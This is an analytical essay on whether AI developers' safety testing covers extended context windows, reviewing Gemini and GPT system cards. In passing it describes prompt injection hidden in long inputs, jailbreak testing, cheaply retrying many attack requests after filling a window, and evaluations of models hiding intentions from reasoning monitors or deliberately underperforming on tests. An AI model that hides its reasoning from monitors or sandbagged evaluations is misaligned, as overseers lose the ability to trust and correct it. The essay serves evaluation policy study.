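# Do safety evaluations keep pace when AI labs extend context windows?

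## What a context window is and what safety evaluations test

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, grew several hundredfold between 2022 and 2026. Over the same period, the companies that build these models came to test them for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities, usually before release, and to publish some of the results. A company can extend the context window of a model already on sale, months after the tests that supported its release, without running new tests at the same time.

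### Tokens and windows

Models process text in tokens, which range from a single character to a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so three quarters of a word per token is a reasonable estimate. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says a million tokens is about 750,000 words on its older models and about 555,000 on those since Claude Opus 4.7. Two context windows with the same token limit can therefore differ by about a quarter in how much text they hold.

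Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to "working memory", separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from. Everything in a session counts towards it: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any documents, the earlier conversation, and the reply as the model writes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

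The programmer Simon Willison has logged context window sizes since 2023 in *20 posts tagged “long-context”*. He equates 200,000 tokens with around 500 pages, or about 400 tokens a page, and a million tokens with around seven novels. The Python files of a command-line tool he maintains came to 63,014 tokens, and the whole project plus the discussion of one proposed change came to 202,680.

In the summer of 2022, the makers of NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning documents, could fit about 1,500 words into the context window. By December 2023, Anthropic was offering 200,000 tokens with Claude 2.1, while Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720. Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024 with 128,000 tokens for general use and a million in a limited preview. Million-token windows reached Alibaba's openly downloadable Qwen2.5 models in January 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in April and Anthropic's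 Claude Sonnet 4 in August. Meta had advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout that April.

A context window of a million tokens is now typical. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four current Claude models, and AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor of browser extensions, lists 1,048,576 tokens for each Gemini 4 model. Growth has been uneven, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after GPT-4.1 but gave it well under half the window, 400,000 tokens according to the headline of eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists 524,288 tokens for that model, which xAI released in August 2026. A few products have larger windows. The start-up Subquadratic announced a model with a 12-million-token window in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to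 AI* (2026).

### How a window grows

The direct way to extend a context window is to train the model on longer sequences. This takes a lot of computation because a standard model compares every token in its input with every other. There are *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, so ten times the text requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Long texts are also rarer than short ones in training data, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Researchers have therefore put much work into extending the context windows of models first trained on shorter text.

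Stretching a context window usually means changing how the model represents word order. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on the token's position. Comparing two tokens then reflects the distance between them. Beyond the longest distance seen in training, the model encounters some angles it wasn't trained on, and its performance breaks down. Rescaling slows the rotation or compresses the position numbers into the range used in training. The same angle then represents a different distance than it did in training, so stretching can change how the model behaves.

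In the usual scheme, the coordinates come in pairs, and pair *n* turns by 10000^(−2*n*/*d*) radians per token, where *d* is the number of coordinates, so later pairs turn more slowly. In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) worked this out for Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Within that length, 92 of its 128 coordinates complete at least one full turn. The other 36 do not, and these cause the trouble on longer inputs. The team extended the model past 100,000 tokens by raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and training briefly on texts no longer than before. Using a base of 500 and tuning texts of 16,000 tokens, they extended it to almost a million tokens, so a stretched model's window can be about sixty times longer than any text used to tune it.

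*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong inside an unstretched model when its input exceeds the training length. A component that has nothing useful to look up normally places its attention on a "sink", usually the first token, which carries little meaning. Past the training length, the rotation scatters the internal representations, the sink stops working, and the component attends to irrelevant tokens instead. Both teams judged their remedies by how well a model predicted text or retrieved information, and neither measure would detect a change in what the model refuses to do.

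A company can also lengthen a window by raising a limit in the product without changing the model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it offered a window of 200,000 tokens but said that all three models could accept more than a million and that select customers might get the larger size. Limits also differ by seller. Claude Opus 4.8 has a million tokens on Anthropic's own service and 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. xAI lists Grok 4.20 at one million tokens, while Google Cloud lists it at two million. Users of the Gemini app get 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens depending on what they pay, and Android Authority has criticised Google for not making the difference between the model's window and the chat's clearer.

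The default context length, the window a product uses unless the user changes it, can be even smaller. Willison sent his 63,014 tokens of Python to one of the million-token Qwen models through Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. The answer seemed to describe only the last file, because Ollama's default was 2,048 tokens and it had dropped the rest.

Customers see a larger limit whichever of these routes a lab takes, but the routes affect earlier safety results differently. After further training or rescaling, those results come from a somewhat different model. If the lab changes only the limit, the model is the same, but it may have been tested only on inputs much shorter than customers can now send.

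### What developers test

Developers publish their tests in a system card, which some call a model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model sold with two levels of safeguards. It describes how Anthropic trained the model, what its staff and outside testers tried, how the model scored and what Anthropic concluded about risk. The card is over 200 pages long, but Google's are often far shorter.

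In the simplest safety evaluation, testers send the model a single harmful request and score the reply. They also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because a model that declined everything would pass the harmful half of the test but be useless. The share of requests a model declines is its refusal rate, which means little unless the developer reports it separately for harmful and harmless requests. A multi-turn test scores a whole conversation, in which a user may approach a forbidden subject gradually. Single-request and multi-turn tests can give different results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, yet did about as well as its predecessor over several turns. A multi-turn test can still be short, since a dozen exchanges can fit into a few thousand tokens.

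Agent tests give the model tools, such as a browser or a programming environment, and check whether it will carry out a malicious job. They also cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent opens. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could help someone determined to misuse it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The test results informed its decision to release Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

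The card's table of contents lists "Long context" under capabilities, near mathematics and web search. This does not show how long the inputs in the safety tests were, since an agent test can fill much of a context window without being listed under that heading.

### Finding a sentence is a different skill

The test most closely associated with long windows is the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one sentence in a very long document and asks a question that only this sentence answers. The score can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. In Anthropic's early tests, Claude 2.1 found the sentence 27% of the time, but 98% of the time when the testers ended the prompt with the start of a reply introducing the most relevant sentence. Harder retrieval tests have since replaced the needle test. In March 2026, Anthropic opened the million-token window of two models to all customers.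 Its announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, supports the change with a score of 78.3% on one of the harder tests, MRCR v2.

Such scores matter to buyers because recall tends to decline as the window fills, which engineers call context rot. But they are a poor guide even to closely related skills. Willison reports on AbsenceBench, a test in which a model sees a text, then a copy with parts missing, and must name those parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, scored 96% on sequences of numbers and 40% on changes to computer code.

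Retrieval tests don't measure safety. They contain no harmful requests and no attacker, so a model could score perfectly and still comply with whatever instructions it found. Good retrieval may even help an attacker, since a model that can find one sentence in 500 pages can also find a malicious instruction planted there.

### Why length might matter for safety, and why it might not

Training data is one reason for concern. Anthropic's engineers write that models have less experience with dependencies that span an entire long input because most of their training sequences were short. If the examples that teach a model to refuse are also mostly short, which seems likely given how people write them, then at 800,000 tokens the model relies on refusal behavior it learned from examples of a few hundred tokens.

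Models may also follow instructions less reliably when a lot of other text surrounds them. Paul Gauthier, who develops the programming tool aider, complained in January 2025 that every model he used became confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that models stopped obeying their system prompts. This is one developer's experience with models that are now old, but system prompts are still used as a safeguard. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product improved the way Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. Some of that protection would be lost if the model followed those instructions less reliably in long contexts.

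A long window also allows uses that a short one rules out. A single request to a million-token Claude model can include 600 images or PDF pages, compared with 100 for a model with a 200,000-token window, and an attacker could hide an instruction in any page that comes from an outside source. A user can also paste in a whole code base and ask for its weaknesses, or fill the prompt with hundreds of examples of the behaviour they want the model to copy.

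However, a larger window does not add to the model's knowledge. If the model could not explain how to make a nerve agent at 200,000 tokens, raising the product's limit does not change that, although a user could now supply far more source material. Anthropic's engineers also say that performance declines gradually as context grows, and that models remain highly capable at longer lengths. If safe behaviour declines in the same way, tests at moderate lengths would give some warning.

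Agent tests may already test much of a model's long-context behaviour, since an agent that works for hours accumulates a long record of its own actions. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks. But the model's context window holds one million tokens, so a run of several million must have dropped or summarised earlier material. The total length of such a run therefore overstates how much the model had in its context at any one moment.

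Both sets of reasons are plausible. Deciding between them requires a length sweep, in which testers run the same test at several input lengths and keep everything else fixed.

### Five questions about a launch

What a developer has published about a context extension, meaning any change that lets users give a model more tokens than before, comes down to the answers to five questions:

1. Did the developer publish a safety document for the launch, or update an existing one?
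2. Does the document name the new window?
3. Did the developer report tests of usefulness at that length?
4. Did it report safety tests at that length?
5. Did it tie a decision about release to those safety tests?

The early questions are much easier to answer than the later ones. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a window of up to a million tokens, which is enough to answer the first two. Anthropic's MRCR score is enough for the third. To answer the fourth, a developer has to report the length of the inputs in a safety test, which it can easily leave out even when the inputs were long. To answer the fifth, it has to explain what it would have done if the results had been worse.

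A "no" to the fourth question means that the developer published no such test, though it may still have run one. Companies withhold some results because they would help attackers or are commercially sensitive, and sometimes omit the length tested because nobody thought it worth recording. Publication can also lag behind release. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) described a model with a million-token window that was already available and promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash warns that it may change as new evaluations come in, so an answer that was correct at launch can be out of date a few months later.

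If a company publishes no safety result at the full context length, that is still weak evidence that it has no reassuring one. A company with a reassuring result has a reason to publish it, especially when it publishes a retrieval score for the same length. But this inference depends on guesses about the company's motives, and it can't distinguish between a test that nobody ran, one that went badly, and one whose results the company kept internal.

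## Google's one-million-token preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro and let selected customers send it up to a million tokens at once. The company called this the longest context window of any large-scale model at the time. It also said it was still developing safety tests for the model's new long-context abilities. The natural place to look for the results of those tests is the model cards Google has since published for more than a dozen later Gemini models.

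### The launch

*Our next-generation model*, by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, gives the sizes of the context windows. Gemini 1.0 had a window of 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro came with 128,000 as standard, and a limited group of developers and business customers could try it with a million, enough for an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 700,000 words. In research, Google had run the model on ten million tokens. Standard and preview customers used the same model, so Google only had to raise the limit to go from 128,000 tokens to a million.

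To show that 1.5 Pro could use inputs of up to a million tokens, Google reported that the model found a passage hidden in them 99% of the time on a needle-in-a-haystack test. In a test closer to real work, Google gave the model a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person working from the same manual.

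The Kalamang result is relevant to safety because a model that can learn a skill from its prompt may do things for a user who supplies the right manual that it can't do for a tester who asks a short question. How much this matters depends on how hard the manual is to get. Someone who already has detailed instructions for making a weapon needs less help from a model, though they may still need help understanding the instructions.

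### What Google had tested

Hassabis wrote that Google had taken the same approach to safety as for Gemini 1.0 and had run evaluations in areas including content safety (material that the company's policies forbid) and representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group. He added that Google was "developing further tests that account for the novel long-context capabilities" of the model. Google opened the preview the same day, before those tests were complete.

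The sentence leaves open whether Google had already run some safety tests on long inputs. "Further" could mean more tests of that kind, or that the standard evaluations did not cover long context at all. The second reading fits the wording better, because Hassabis introduced the new tests as going beyond the evaluations he had just described. The inherited tests were also probably short, since any prompt Google had written for Gemini 1.0 had to fit into 32,000 tokens, about 3% of the new window.

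Google said that it was also continuously developing new usefulness tests for the long window. But on launch day it published a usefulness score at long lengths and no corresponding safety score.

### Whether a limited preview was a reasonable way to start

There is a reasonable case for opening the preview early. Developers had to sign up, business customers went through their account teams, and Google (2024) labelled the million-token window "experimental" in a separate post for developers. Everyone else would get 128,000 tokens at the wider release. Testers can't easily guess what people will do with an hour of video or a whole code base in the prompt. A small group of customers can show them while limiting the harm from mistakes. If Google had waited for a full set of tests, it would have had to design them with few examples of real use.

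The strength of this defence depends on what decides when the next stage begins. In a release staged for safety, the developer looks for particular problems in the early stage and delays the next one if it finds them. Hassabis wrote that the wider release would come "when the model is ready" and that Google planned to sell longer windows "as we improve the model". He named improvements to speed, computing requirements and user experience. He did not say that Google had to finish the long-context safety tests first. Google may have had such a condition internally, but readers of the post could not tell what result would have kept the window at 128,000 tokens.

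Based on the launch post alone, the answers to the first three of the five questions are yes. Google discussed safety, though without giving results, named the new context window, and reported a usefulness score for it. The answers to the last two are no, because the post contains no safety result at a million tokens and no release decision that depended on one. Google also published a technical report on the model, which these answers do not take into account.

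A limited preview was a sensible way to begin. It is harder to assess what Google published once million-token windows were an ordinary feature of its models.

### Gemini 2.5: retrieval by length, safety as an average

Gemini 1.5 Pro later accepted two million tokens, according to a comparison table in *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025). The same table lists one million for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's main models have stayed at about that length since. The later launches were therefore new models at a context length Google had already offered, and Google had had time to finish the tests it promised.

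Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of commitments the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. The first card followed later that month, at least two weeks after the million-token model came into use.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, reports that the newer version averaged 93.0% on the retrieval test MRCR for inputs up to 128,000 tokens and scored 82.9% at a million. Google said it included the second figure "to show the capability of the model at full length". The scores are not strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other applies to a single length, but customers can at least see how the model performed with a full window.

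The card's table of content-safety results has no such breakdown. In automated tests of text answers, the newer version broke Google's content rules 8.6 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives neither the underlying violation rates nor the length of the prompts, and an average of this kind can hide a problem with long inputs. Suppose that one test prompt in twenty was very long, and that violations fell by 10 points on the short prompts but rose by 20 points on the long ones. The overall change would be

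0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 20 = −8.5 points,

almost exactly the improvement Google reported. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figure could not reveal it. If all the prompts were short, the figure has no bearing on long ones at all. The choice of baseline makes the result harder still to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the model for which Google had promised long-context tests, and doing better than it on average does not show how either model behaves at a million tokens.

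The tests for dangerous capabilities were more varied. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google used multiple-choice questions and open questions about "succinct steps" in a longer process. These prompts were probably short. The cybersecurity and stealth tests were agent tests, which can run much longer. Google's summary gives how many tasks the model solved, such as 4 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, but not how many tokens each attempt used.

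For the May update, Google DeepMind reassessed child safety and repeated some of the cybersecurity tests. It relied on the March version's results for the other dangerous capabilities, in line with its policy of testing at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability. The testers' choice of inputs matters more when one set of results supports several releases.

The Gemini Team's discussion of long context in the later technical report concerns quality in retrieval, reasoning over long inputs, and video. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled a one-second event from a 46-minute video. Google also trained the models to work with 66 tokens per video frame instead of 258, so a million tokens could hold about three hours of video instead of one. Users could then supply three times as much footage without a larger context window, and attackers had more frames in which to hide an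 instruction.

### Gemini 3: a warning about long conversations

Google published a model card faster for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its safety documents, dates the card to 18 November 2025, the same month the model came out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a context window of up to a million tokens and includes long context among the tests of usefulness. As before, the content-safety table compares the model with its predecessor and does not separate the results by context length. Violations fell by 10.4 points in text answers but rose by 3.1 points in answers about images. Google's reviewers judged that the results that got worse in its automated tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious.

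The card's list of risks is more informative. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google had named refusing too often and a preachy tone as the main safety limitations. For Gemini 3 Pro it named jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". Google did not say which behaviour might degrade, or after how many turns or tokens. A conversation can have many turns but few tokens, so the problem may have little to do with very long inputs. It is still a reason to test them, because a user who fills the context window through conversation will take many turns to do so.

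Google also ran safety evaluations on Deep Think, an optional mode meant to help Gemini 3 Pro solve harder problems, and reported results "consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". A similar sentence about million-token inputs would have answered the fourth question. According to the card, the model had to meet launch thresholds for child safety, so Google already ties some release decisions to test results. A threshold for long inputs would extend that practice.

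Dangerous-capability tests could also cover long inputs if the scenarios behind them call for it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework) describes how the company looked for plausible ways the model could help someone cause severe harm, drawing on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. For a model with a context window this large, a natural scenario would be someone feeding it thousands of pages of technical papers, and testing that would require long inputs.

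Later cards in the series often refer to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, directs readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* directs them to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card. This avoids repetition, but any detail Google left out when describing its method in one card will also be missing from the next.

### Gemini 4

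Google again gave some customers access before others with Gemini 4 Argon, this time based on who they were. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reported that people who protect computer systems would get it first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in a second post. The index dates Argon's model card to the same day. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security that day.

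This is a better example of a staged release than the 2024 preview. The choice of first users suited a particular risk, since defenders could presumably find and fix weaknesses before attackers had the same model. By the time of general release, a model card was also available, unlike with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), runs to more than 90 pages. It groups tests by type of harm, in line with Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which starts from the capability levels at which a model becomes dangerous. The headings cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; manipulation; loss of control; outside testers' work; and whether the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. No heading up to the start of the alignment assessment, on page 90, mentions context length. This is only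 weak evidence that Google did not test very long inputs, because such tests could appear under jailbreak robustness or under the assessment of whether the model cheats and oversteps its instructions.

Google announced its latest release, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) gives its context window as a million tokens. Five days after the launch, Google DeepMind's index had no model card for Neon, and the date beside Argon's card was still 13 October. The answer to the first question was therefore no, as far as model cards go, and the other four could not be answered without a card. Google may have tested Neon fully and been slow to publish, as it was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may also regard Neon as close enough to Argon for the October results to apply, in which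 case customers would need to know how long the inputs in those tests were.

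## OpenAI: GPT-4.1 without a system card, and later increases

OpenAI released the GPT-4.1 models, its first with a million-token window, in April 2025 and published no system card for them. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared late that spring, but OpenAI maintained that GPT-4.1 did not need one. In its more recent cards, OpenAI reports tests of long conversations and long agent runs. Between model releases, it has also increased the amount of context its products use.

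### What OpenAI tested at a million tokens

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, covers GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. Each accepts up to a million tokens, nearly eight times the 128,000 of their predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI at first offered them only through its API, which developers use to build models into their own software. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to use information anywhere in the million tokens, so customers got a different model as well as a higher limit.

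OpenAI reported four tests of usefulness on long inputs. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, all three models found the hidden text at every position and at every length up to a million tokens. In OpenAI-MRCR, a harder retrieval test, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs. It must then reproduce the answer to a specific request, such as the third. Graphwalks fills the window with a network of points, and the model must list every point a given number of steps from a starting point. In Video-MME, the model answers multiple-choice questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes without subtitles. GPT-4.1 scored 72.0% on it and GPT-4o scored 65.3%.

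For two of these tests, OpenAI gave separate scores for shorter and longer inputs:

| Test and input length | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-MRCR with two identical requests, 128,000 tokens | 57.2% | 47.2% | 36.6% |
| OpenAI-MRCR with two identical requests, 1 million tokens | 46.3% | 33.3% | 12.0% |
| Graphwalks search, under 128,000 tokens | 61.7% | 61.7% | 25.0% |
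| Graphwalks search, over 128,000 tokens | 19.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% |

GPT-4.1's score on Graphwalks fell by more than two-thirds on inputs too long for GPT-4o to accept, although the needle test showed no effect of length on these models.

The launch post contains no safety results at any length, and Graphwalks doesn't measure refusals. But applying a rule from the start of the window to a request at the end is closer to Graphwalks than to finding a needle, because the model must connect two distant parts of its input. OpenAI advised developers, in guidance Willison quoted at the launch, that where they place instructions can affect performance in long contexts, and a safety rule in a system prompt is one such instruction.

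### The missing system card

In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson answered a question about the company's policy by pointing to two documents. The first, the Preparedness Framework, is the company's policy on severe risks and focuses on releases that might plausibly cross a new danger threshold. The second, a 2023 post, limited OpenAI's commitment to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model by that standard, so the commitment did not cover it. However, CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI had published safety reports for earlier models that it had made by further training existing ones.

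Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, which tests AI systems by attacking them, objected to how OpenAI applied the distinction. OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model with businesses, and he expected many businesses to switch. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

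SplxAI also built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules in the system prompt and tested it on more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the prompt the team had written for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older model to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. A prompt written from scratch to follow OpenAI's new guidance did better, but it took the team four to five hours.

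SplxAI's business is finding such problems, and its test covered one invented chatbot. The test also has little to do with long inputs, because the instructions for GPT-4.1 were just under 1,400 words, or about 0.2% of the window. It does show that a business could not assume safeguards that worked with GPT-4o would work as well with GPT-4.1, even in a short prompt.

### OpenAI's reply and the safety evaluations hub

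When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May 2025, a month after the API launch, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, responded to the criticism. According to McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, Heidecke said the model built on the safety work for GPT-4o and performed "at parity" with it on the company's standard safety evaluations. He added that GPT-4.1 introduced no "new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" and did not surpass OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in intelligence.

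The same day, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a public page of results that it promised to update periodically. The page covers four kinds of test: requests for forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI describes what each test measures and how it scores the answers, but does not mention the length of the inputs. It calls the hub a snapshot of a subset of its safety work, so other results may exist.

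According to scores reported by VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 avoided unsafe answers in 99% of standard tests of forbidden requests and 86% of harder ones. It scored 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test that OpenAI scores on the most successful tenth of jailbreak techniques for each request. It scored 0.71 for following the system prompt when a user's message conflicted with it. Each test has a single score, and most of the inputs were probably short. The system prompt score matters most for long contexts, because the model already failed a good share of these tests without several hundred thousand tokens of other text following the system prompt.

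GPT-4.1 can match GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard tests and still show the threefold increase that SplxAI found. OpenAI's tests mainly check whether a model breaks OpenAI's rules, while SplxAI checked whether it followed a particular customer's rules.

### Did the longer window change the risk?

Heidecke treats risk as depending on how intelligent a model is and how people interact with it, so if a new model changes neither, the safety work on older models largely carries over. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend testing time, but it is less convincing for a model with eight times the context window.

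The comparison with o3 concerns general ability, but a less intelligent model can still do a job that a more intelligent one can't if the material fits only in the less intelligent model's context window. OpenAI's launch table has no scores above 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 or o3-mini, so it doesn't compare GPT-4.1 with them at the new lengths. The investment firm Carlyle, an OpenAI customer, found GPT-4.1 50% better at retrieving information from very large, dense documents, and said it was the first model to overcome several problems the firm had seen in others. The same ability would help someone searching a large body of stolen files or technical papers.

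The longer window did not create a new way of interacting in ChatGPT, because OpenAI kept the existing limits there. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists them as 8,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for Pro. Heidecke's statement therefore fits the ChatGPT release he was announcing, but it fits the API less well, because developers there had already had a million tokens for a month.

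The API still took in text and returned text, but the companies selling the model advertised new uses for it. OpenAI wrote that better long-context comprehension and instruction following made GPT-4.1 considerably more effective at powering agents. Microsoft, which sold the model through Azure, recommended the long window for "multi-step agents that increase context as they operate". Such an agent also keeps more text from strangers in its context, which adds to the risk of prompt injection.

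The low price also made long attacks cheap to try. Willison calculated that a million-token input to GPT-4.1 nano cost 10 cents, or 2.5 cents if the user sent the same text again within about five to ten minutes. Someone could fill the window once and then try a thousand different final requests in quick succession for about $25 in input charges. The price doesn't show whether such attempts would succeed, but outside researchers later tested GPT-4.1 nano on long inputs.

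The best defence of OpenAI's decision is that million-token windows were not new. Google had offered one to selected customers more than a year earlier, so anyone who needed a million tokens to do harm could have tried a Gemini model first. This is a strong argument when the concern is catastrophic misuse. It is less relevant to a bank that uses GPT-4.1 to serve customers and needs to know whether this particular model will follow its rules at 600,000 tokens.

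OpenAI had already built million-token inputs for its retrieval tests, and it had a set of harmful requests for the hub. With little extra work, it could have placed those requests at the end of the long inputs to get an initial safety score at full length. OpenAI may have done this, but neither the launch post nor the hub reports it.

### Length in the system cards of 2026

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, also had a context window of about a million tokens (OpenAI lists 1,050,000). This time OpenAI published a detailed safety document, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In its discussion of the results, OpenAI does not break down any safety score by input length, but several of the tests come closer to measuring safety with long inputs than anything it published for GPT-4.1.

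OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model by simulating users who hold long conversations and react to what the model writes. It counted every reply that broke its rules instead of scoring only the last one. The company explained that some problems may appear only "over the course of long exchanges", a risk already visible in long ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.4 did better than earlier models on these tests. OpenAI also replaced StrongReject with a jailbreak test in which the attacker adapts and escalates over several turns. It does not say how many turns or tokens either test involved.

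Another test checked whether programming agents on long runs could undo their own changes after many steps without damaging the user's work. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to do this and says it was much better at it than earlier models. To keep track of who changed what, the model must use a long history correctly, so this is probably the closest the card comes to a long-context safety test of ordinary work.

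Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested it on realistic traffic. The company took anonymised conversations from recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often the replies would break OpenAI's rules. No conversation in the sample could have been longer than GPT-5.2's 400,000-token window, so the check could not cover the upper 60% of GPT-5.4's window. OpenAI acknowledges that past traffic is an imperfect guide to future use, and extending the window makes a mismatch certain because past traffic can't include the new lengths.

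In the card's cybersecurity tests, an outside security firm, Irregular, deliberately kept the context short. It gave GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns to complete each hacking challenge and applied compaction every 100,000 tokens, replacing the long history with a summary so that the model could continue. This let GPT-5.4 work for a very long time while using no more than about a tenth of its window. Irregular chose its techniques to get the best performance out of the model, and compaction may well have helped, given how much models struggle with long inputs. The result is therefore a reasonable estimate of what GPT-5.4 could do for a hacker, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves with 800,000 tokens of unsummarised history.

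The card does break down a safety result by length, but by the length of the model's own reasoning. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 could obey instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, because a model with that skill might hide its intentions from a monitor. For reasoning 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 succeeded 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 0.2%. OpenAI reported the scores by length because length affects them so strongly, and the same argument applies to input length.

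In two later system cards, OpenAI varied settings other than context length. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model running several lines of computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the results for one as a good guide to the other, but tested Pro separately where the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks". For the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI plotted performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does, because a curve gives a fuller picture than a single score. A length sweep would plot performance against the number of input tokens in the same way.

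OpenAI also said it would update the preview card when GPT-5.6 became generally available, and it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. So the company already accepts that changing a setting can justify a separate test and that a wider release can justify a new version of a card. Either principle could apply to context length.

### Changing the limit after release

According to *GPT-5.4 deep dive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-5.4's million-token window was at first an experimental feature that users had to switch on. The default window was 272,000 tokens. Longer requests counted double against usage limits, and OpenAI doubled their input price in the API. The default and the price kept most use well below the maximum.

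OpenAI loosened these restrictions in stages. In August 2026, about five weeks after the GPT-5.6 system card, it let ordinary ChatGPT subscribers use the full context window of GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its programming agent, which had previously required an API key. 杨 (2026) reported the change in *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开* for the Chinese news site DoNews. Thibault Sottiaux, the OpenAI engineer who announced it, said the company had tuned the default length for performance and cost, and that users could decide whether to raise it. The change extended the context window for subscribers by giving them access to an existing setting.

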